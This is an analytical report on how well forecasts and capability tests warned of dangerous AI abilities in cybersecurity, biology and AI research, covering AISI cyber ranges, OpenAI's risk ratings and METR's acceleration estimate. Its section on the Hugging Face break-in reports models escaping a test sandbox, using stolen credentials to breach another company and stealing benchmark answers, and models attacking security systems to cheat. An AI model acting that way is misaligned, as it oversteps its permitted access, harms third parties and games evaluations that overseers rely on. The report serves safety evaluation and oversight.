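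*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on an earlier tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions in 2022. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, both groups did much better overall than educated members of the public, but they underestimated AI progress. Despite their good general record, superforecasters underestimated AI most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

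### Two opposite mistakes in biology

The largest known forecasting error on a safety milestone appears in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would reach various abilities. One of these was matching the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

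The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants in its survey expected AI to match the best team only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than those participants forecast.

The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached the milestone. A government that relied on the experts' forecast dates would have planned for the higher risk to begin in the 2030s, although by their own reasoning it already applied.

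Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025.

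| | With the internet only | With the internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all participants | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to help a lot, but the groups with and without AI did about equally well. With only around four or five successes in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result is still strong evidence against a success rate of 27%, which would have meant about 20 successes in the AI group. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, although Parry and colleagues caution that differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

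Forecasters underestimated how soon models would answer difficult laboratory questions, then overestimated how much the answers would help novices do lab work, so moving every forecast a few years earlier would not correct both errors. After seeing the trial's result, they expected the AI group's success rate to reach only 7% in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030.

### A scenario that ran too fast

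Forecasts from people who expect very rapid progress have also missed. *AI 2027*, the scenario published in April 2025, predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, estimates that the scenario's quantitative measures advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace.

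The forecasters use this figure to adjust later dates. In the scenario, AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 was 21 months after publication, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months, so this period would start at the end of 2027 and last until mid-2029. The forecasters also expect slower growth in computing power and research staff, so they move the whole period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

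The adjustment depends on how the grades are combined. It averages categories of predictions so that compute, which accounts for 7 of the 15 predictions, doesn't dominate. The median of the individual predictions is 84% of the expected pace, and using it instead would bring the start forward by about seven months, to May 2027.

The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which version is checked. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on their published chart, which contained an error. AI's effect on the speed of AI research was smaller than the scenario projected. The scenario's dates were too early on most of these measures, but revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, so a developer that had assumed everything would happen more slowly would have been wrong about revenue.

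The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened them slightly. Revisions like these are reasonable when new evidence arrives, but a developer that scheduled its safeguards around the forecast would have to change the schedule repeatedly.

### What the 2026 expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult coding benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that this was only 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved 3 of them.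 The gain in ability was therefore smaller than it looks from the scores, but a model had still reached the level forecast for 2030 about five years early.

In April and May 2026, the panel also forecast the time horizon, predicting how long a task models would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

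The same experts expected the 80% horizon to reach 8 hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. The experts' answers imply a sharp slowdown. The horizon would have to double about every 7 months to go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but only about every 39 months to go from there to 8 hours by the end of 2030. The experts might have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other, and some people may not have worked out what their answers implied.

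Longer forecasts are even harder to check. The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition requires one system to outperform very strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a dangerous hacking ability could arrive long before such a system.

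The wording of a question can also shift forecasts as much as a year of new developments. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years closer from one year's survey to the next. Different wordings of the same question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Language models drafted most of this RAND publication, and researchers reviewed and fact-checked it.

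### How small errors move the date

For a time horizon that grows at a steady rate, the number of months until it reaches the danger level is:

Months = d × log₂(D ÷ H)

Here *d* is the doubling time in months, *D* the dangerous horizon and *H* the current one. The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. An error in the doubling time applies to each of these doublings, so it shifts the forecast date more when the threshold is further away. An error in the current horizon shifts the date by the same amount however far away the threshold is.

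Suppose the current horizon is 16 hours and the doubling time is 4 months. The true doubling time could easily be half a month longer or shorter, and the true horizon could easily be twice or half as long. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

| Danger level | Expected in | Error from the doubling time | Error from the current horizon | Combined error |
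|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 13 months | 1.7 months | 4 months | 4.3 months |
| 1,600 hours | 27 months | 3.3 months | 4 months | 5.2 months |
| 16,000 hours | 40 months | 5.0 months | 4 months | 6.4 months |

For a threshold about a year away, measuring today's models better is more useful than refining the trend. For one more than three years away, the trend matters more. The developer may also be unsure where the danger begins. If it begins at 40 hours instead of 160, models will reach it two doublings, or eight months, earlier.

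The range in the first row also affects when a developer has to start building safeguards. The central forecast is that models will reach 160 hours in 13 months, but if these errors follow a bell curve, there is a 5% chance that this will happen within about 6 months. A developer that needs 6 months to build its safeguards and accepts at most a 5% chance of being late would have to start immediately.

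Uncertainty about the growth rate usually makes a long delay more likely than an arrival that is early by the same amount. Suppose a threshold is 20 index points away and models are expected to gain 16 points a year, which would take them 15 months. If the true rate is 8 points a year higher, they reach the threshold 5 months early, but if it is 8 points lower, they reach it 15 months late. The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues also extend further toward late dates than early ones.

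None of these ranges allows for a change in the trend, such as the one in 2024. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. One of their examples is an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks without human help. A government could prepare its response now and carry it out when such a system appears, even if no one had predicted the year correctly.

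## Did tests in cybersecurity and biology give warning in time?

In both cybersecurity and biology, models have reached developers' thresholds or come too close for developers to rule it out, so the warnings can be compared with what followed. In cybersecurity, rising scores gave months of notice, but OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems before OpenAI had given any model its highest rating. In biology, developers added safeguards during 2025 as models did well on written tests, but a laboratory trial with that year's models found no benefit to novices.

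### From hacking puzzles to simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 with increasingly difficult tests. It first questioned models in a chat, then gave them capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find hidden text (the flag). The hardest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model must combine dozens of steps across many computers.

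According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level cybersecurity puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But each puzzle tests one skill at a time, while a real attack can take skilled people days or weeks of connected work.

To measure this, AISI built The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier. The model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected database, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, so testers can record how far a failed attempt got. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment.

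| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The average number of steps also rose, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. These averages are useful because ten attempts give only a rough completion rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The later version's improvement on The Last Ones could therefore be luck, but that version also completed a range that no model had completed before. Anterola and colleagues give GPT-5.5 two completions instead of three, and counting the third would add $3 billion a year to their estimate of its potential harm.

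Both versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, and AISI points out that such improvements don't always come with a new release. A developer that tests a model once and keeps improving it can't assume the first result still holds.

The ranges were also easier than most real targets, because nobody was defending the networks and there was no penalty for setting off a security alert. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate set of ranges published in June, included some of these missing obstacles. Models completed a fair share of the tasks, but their results varied from run to run, and they triggered decoys and left signs that defenders could notice. The paper concluded that they were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". However, a model that usually fails can still do damage if it makes enough attempts, and a month later OpenAI's models broke into a real company.

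### A trend that kept speeding up

AISI also estimates models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks. It uses single tasks rather than ranges, because two ranges are too few to fit a curve. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for this capability fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate was measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

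Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 with a time horizon of 16 minutes, 4.9 doublings short of 8 hours. At the November rate, models would have reached 8 hours around the end of 2028, and at the revised February rate, in August 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

Six tasks are a small sample, and models might do worse on other long ones. Experts also estimated the lengths of most tasks in the suite instead of timing people on them. But the February estimate didn't depend heavily on any one model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever result was left out. METR's data on general software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The trend fit past results well but predicted the next three months poorly.

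After Mythos Preview, the suite could hardly measure the best models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI couldn't tell how quickly success would fall on longer ones. When AISI removed the token limit, models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. The limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models easy to compare over time, but an attacker can use far more. A developer that used this horizon as an alarm would have to set the threshold lower to allow for that.

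A timely warning also depends on when results are published. The February revision was internal, and AISI's public post about it came after Mythos Preview had overtaken the new trend. An outside company relying on AISI's published figures would have learned at the same time that the pace was faster and that Mythos Preview had exceeded the new trend.

### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's ratings are the clearest record of a developer responding to rising cyber scores. The main events, together with those outside the company, were:

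| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August to November 2025 | OpenAI's puzzle scores rise from 27% to 76% | Test scores |
| December 2025 | OpenAI warns that coming models may reach High | Forecast |
| February 2026 | OpenAI first treats a model as High | Precaution |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones | Test scores |
| May 2026 | Behaviour that later leads to the break-in appears at OpenAI | Internal incidents |
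| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Public incident |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical | Test scores and experts |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Test scores and experts |
| 1 December 2026 | AISI reports that two Astra models solved its hardest range | Test scores |

The first warning worked much as it should in theory. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's hacking puzzles in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. OpenAI then announced that some of its next models might reach High and described the safeguards it was preparing, including access limits and systems to detect misuse. About two months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

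The move to Critical was more abrupt. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that tests in the previous few days had shown large gains in Astra, a model still in development. The company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use in which the model had access to tools.

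On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

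Specialists then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This evidence matches the wording of the threshold much more closely than a puzzle score does, but applying the threshold still required judgement. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and the post describes two. OpenAI also set no score at which a model becomes Critical.

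Only 25 days passed between "cannot rule out" and the Critical rating, though OpenAI began tightening security before it was sure. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at High, but during development for a model at Critical, whether or not it plans to release the model. By 7 August, Astra was already in training and in internal use. A warning based on tests of the dangerous model itself comes too late to prepare for a threshold that applies during development.

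### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyberattack skills, in an environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in software that the environment used to install packages, and used it to reach the internet. Once online, they inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might have the benchmark's solutions. They used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers, and took the solutions from its production database.

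Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity. OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI concluded that the abilities that models had shown in AISI's tests "do apply in real-world settings".

This happened more than three weeks before OpenAI said that any model might be Critical. The models had attacked two companies' systems to get a good test result, which looks a lot like the new kinds of attack that the Critical threshold describes. But it isn't clear how much of the work GPT-5.6 Sol did without the stronger prototype, or whether the systems count as hardened. OpenAI was still describing GPT-5.6 Sol as High in August.

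A Critical rating might have helped, since it would have required safeguards during development. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. The company had left them off to measure the models' full ability, as testers are supposed to do for an early warning. A test of maximum ability can therefore be riskier than ordinary use, and the test environment needs protection before anyone knows the score.

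Capability tests also don't measure what a model will do without instructions. OpenAI had asked its models to solve hacking problems, not to attack Hugging Face. After the incident, it built a test that gives models very hard or impossible problems alongside tempting ways to cheat. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. Ranking the two by hacking ability would have made Astra look riskier.

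Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several cases in which its models exploited security flaws and escaped their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that this behaviour began more than two months before the break-in. These incidents were better evidence of what was coming than any benchmark score, but no threshold covered them, so nothing required OpenAI to respond.

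These details come from OpenAI's own technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published a separate analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore can't show how clear the signs were in May and June.

The break-in brought a stronger response than the test scores had. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run. That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI had previously monitored its riskiest internal work but not every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model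 at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This extra computing helps explain why a developer might wait for strong evidence before extending such measures.

### A range that was meant to last

AISI had recognised in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy. With help from the security company SpecterOps, it spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a research company's network with much stronger protection. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no route planted by the designers for the model to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

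AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had done so in every completed run.

| Model | Completed attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Because the range was an all-or-nothing test, it gave no warning before results jumped from never passing to always passing. The time spent building it was also a problem. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, it will have more than doubled by the time a range that takes five months to build is ready.

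The results do support OpenAI's decision to rate Astra higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, since AISI's range separated the two models in the same way. They came three months after OpenAI announced the rating. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy even though it had taken part in a real break-in in July, so failing a hard range is not good evidence that a model is harmless.

AISI's test has important weaknesses. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. AISI plans to fix this and to test future models from starting points both inside and outside the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that automated protection was running but no security team was responding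 to alerts, and that the network was small and lacked the cloud services most organisations use. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards.

Larger budgets, better tools or a person guiding the model could also improve the results, and AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered the result a significant step up, but not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

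Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that sceptics had questioned the earlier alarm over Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on a range of tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. That is a fair reason not to treat a score as a prediction of disaster, but it is weaker evidence about ability, because OpenAI released the model with safeguards against cyber misuse, and a skilled attacker still needs a target, a way in and a motive. By December, separate AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). None of these reports establishes that a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level was responsible.

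In cybersecurity, the amount of warning depended on the danger. Test scores gave outsiders about two months' notice of the High rating. In April, four months before OpenAI raised the possibility of a Critical rating, AISI's cyber range results showed that models could carry out long attacks, but specialists' judgement decided that rating. The danger that occurred was an attack by a company's own models during a test. The useful warning of it came from small incidents, which OpenAI had about two months to act on but missed.

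### What a biology test can measure

The simplest biology tests cover published facts or laboratory protocols. The Virology Capabilities Test is harder because its questions are about troubleshooting experiments with viruses, which takes knowledge that people often acquire by doing the work. Virologists also took the test, so a model's score can be compared with theirs.

OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team of virologists by April 2025. A model that beats specialists on such questions can give a novice expert advice at any hour, but the novice may still not know what to ask, recognise when an experiment has gone wrong, or carry out the advice correctly.

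OpenAI acted sooner on its biology results than it later did on its cybersecurity results. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it described the safeguards, outside testing and security controls it was adding. Later that year, it raised its rating for biological and similar weapons to High. Such decisions relied mostly on evidence of what models knew and could explain.

AISI went further by checking in a real laboratory whether written protocols would work. The protocols were for viral recovery, the process of recreating a virus from scratch. Non-experts with an AI model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The study is included in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 advanced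 models in fields that include chemistry and biology.

This is measured uplift rather than a test score, but it covers only the writing. AISI also reports from internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help. To count that as uplift, researchers need to know how often similar novices succeed without the help.

### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, the nonprofit whose results the forecasters had tried to predict, made that comparison in its trial. It randomly assigned the novices to the two groups, and its main measure was whether each novice completed all three laboratory tasks.

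| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who completed all the tasks | 5 of 76 | 4 of 77 |
| Success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with AI did 1.4 percentage points worse. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval from about 9 points worse to 6 points better. As a ratio, the uplift is 0.79, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 2.8.

The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold uplift for these novices, which would have raised their success rate from 6.6% to about 33%. It can't rule out a twofold uplift, the level Anthropic has used as a warning sign. A trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI raised the success rate to at least around 22%.

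This result is consistent with the high scores on the virology test because the test and the trial measure different things. On the test, the model only has to answer a problem that someone has already described clearly. In the trial, people had to notice problems, describe them to the model and carry out its advice by hand, and they could do this poorly even when the advice was excellent.

Counting only the people who complete every task also hides smaller benefits. For example, if novices had a 40% chance of completing each of three tasks, 6.4% would complete all three. If AI raised the chance on one task to 55%, the overall rate would rise to only 8.8%. That is about two more successes among 77 people, too few to distinguish from luck. A trial that also compares the groups on each task is more informative, for the same reason that testers count steps in a cyber range.

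AISI's fivefold result can also be right. A model can write a good protocol almost by itself, so novices who use one produce better protocols. If most novices then fail because they lack practical skill, a better protocol makes little difference to how many finish. Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 AI had made the work much easier to plan but not much easier to carry out. That could change as models improve, or if novices learn to use them better.

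### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones, which could do far more damage. The company tests for each separately, since a model could be very helpful with established methods and still help little with anything new.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, even though the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Significant help is not enough to reach this higher level, because Anthropic also has to decide whether the help would extend to weapons that don't exist yet.

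Test scores can contribute less to the decision about CB-2, which concerns unknown weapons, than to one about known weapons. When a procedure is established, testers can check a model's answer against what specialists already know. There is no answer key for an unknown weapon, and nobody could responsibly build the weapon to check the answer. Testers have to use related but harmless research tasks, and experts judge how far success on them would carry over to weapons work, so careful experts could look at the same scores and disagree about CB-2.

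In biology, test scores gave the first warning, and expert judgement then led to a decision. OpenAI's June 2025 announcement came about two months after o3's result. If the Active Site trial is a fair guide, the safeguards that followed arrived before AI was of much practical use to novices, so for them the warning came in time and perhaps early. Trained biologists might gain much more from a model's answers because they already have the practical skills the novices lacked, but a trial of novices can't show how much more.

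## How would anyone know that AI is speeding up AI research?

In cybersecurity and biology, testers can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. In AI research, the danger is that AI could make the research much faster, so that models reach every other threshold sooner than developers expect. In the earlier example, an alarm at a time horizon of 17 hours came 13 months before measured scores reached the danger level. At twice the pace, scores would reach that level six and a half months after the alarm, but the developer might wait up to three months for the next test and would then need six months for its safeguards alone.

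### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold is roughly two years of progress in one year. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, describes this as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement also includes a rate of progress, one generation in a fifth of the usual time.

Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of AI research instead of the expected harm because automating that research has no single path to harm. Automation could, however, make other risks worse, such as people losing control of AI systems or a few people gaining too much power.

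A rate also covers the case where AI speeds up research substantially before automating all of it, which is easy to overlook if the threshold is full automation. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had missed this possibility. If AI did half of a team's work almost instantly, the team would work twice as fast, even though people still did the other half.

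A developer can test a new model's hacking skill within days, but to see whether AI progress has sped up, the developer needs to compare several models finished months apart.

### Testing for a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose a three-step test. A developer or auditor first quantifies AI progress, then works out the baseline trend, and finally checks whether a new model breaks it.

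For the first step, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. According to notes by hugobowne, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added its own benchmarks. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal and public data, so scores on the AECI and the public index aren't comparable. Outsiders also can't recalculate AECI scores.

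The second step requires choosing a baseline period, and the choice can decide the result. On the public index, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 16 afterwards. A developer whose models now gained 28 points a year would be improving 3.5 times as fast as in the first period, but only 1.75 times as fast as in the second. If the threshold were double the baseline rate, the developer would have crossed it only when measured against the first period.

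The earlier speed-up probably had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures with data from 2023 onward. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves fitted almost as well on any one measure, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate. A new training method can produce the same kind of break in the trend as AI doing research, so a change in slope doesn't show which one caused it.

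### How long a doubling takes to show

Suppose a developer's models have been gaining 15 points a year and the pace doubles to 30. After three months, they are only 3.75 points above the old trend. Individual models often land a few points above or below a trend line, so one good score at that stage is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

More models give a better estimate. In the standard formula for fitting a straight line, the uncertainty in the pace is:

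SE = σ ÷ √Σ(t − t̄)²

SE is the standard error of the pace, σ is the typical distance between a model's score and the line, *t* is each model's date in years, and t̄ is the average date. The table assumes that σ is 2 points, that the developer finishes a leading model every two months, and that it knows the old pace exactly.

| Time since the pace doubled | Gap between old and new trends | 95% range for the new pace | As a multiple of the old pace |
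|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 points | 13–47 points a year | 0.9–3.1 |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 19–41 points a year | 1.3–2.7 |
| 8 months | 10 points | 23–37 points a year | 1.5–2.5 |
| 12 months | 15 points | 26–34 points a year | 1.7–2.3 |

After six months, the developer can be fairly sure that progress has sped up. By then its models have gained 15 points, more than the typical gap between two generations. Even after a year, the developer can't tell a doubling from a 1.7-fold speed-up.

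A developer that waits for its central estimate to pass 2 will miss a true doubling about half the time. An early warning at 1.5 works better. With six months of data, it would catch about 92% of true doublings and give a false alarm about 8% of the time when the pace had not changed.

A single large jump can also look like a faster pace. If one model gains an extra 6 points and progress then continues at the old rate, later models will stay 6 points above the old trend. A doubled pace would take nearly five months to produce the same gap. A developer that looked only at the latest score during those months could easily mistake the jump for a doubling.

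This problem came up in the debate about Anthropic. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Scores from Anthropic's newer internal models no longer fit a single jump, and they raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

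### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made those internal scores public. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

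The data included scores for three unreleased models, identified to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR could see the scores but didn't have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

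METR compared the growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

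Anthropic progressed at an estimated 1.9 times the old pace, close to its threshold of two years of progress in one. But other analyses give estimates as low as 1.1, well below the 95% interval. That interval reflects only the uncertainty within one method, and the choice of method matters at least as much.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the real speed-up is smaller than it looks. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. Naam favours a version of the first explanation. He thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading developers.

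Combining data from several companies can also show an acceleration that none of them experienced. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found this effect in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and by May 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total sped up mainly because Anthropic had become a larger share of it. A trend in the industry's best scores can steepen in the same way when a fast-improving company takes the lead.

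The index may overstate or understate progress. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of its tasks have answers that a program or another model can check, so the faster pace may not extend to messier work. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently and that the index had sometimes understated gains in real-world impact, according to the METR summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

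The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Zvi, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because METR's staff began as doubters, they are less likely to have simply found what they were looking for. Most, but not all, of the people who worked on the project agreed with the estimate of 2.

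### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

Progress can double for reasons other than AI's help, such as a company hiring more researchers, buying more computers or finding a better training method. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, so that can't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

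Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano for a different view. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, because spending covers far more than training runs, including staff, data and the computers that researchers use for experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI, so their work is a reason to treat the 80% as a guess rather than a measurement.

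The 80% figure matters because Anthropic's threshold could apply either to the company's total pace or only to the part due to AI. A doubling from any cause would cross the threshold under the first reading, but METR's central figures fall a little short under the second. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributed 80% of the increase, or 0.8. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). If the total speed-up was threefold, the same calculation gives about 2.1 times.

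Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up so far came from AI assisting people rather than working entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. A test that checks only whether a model can replace a researcher would therefore have missed most of the speed-up.

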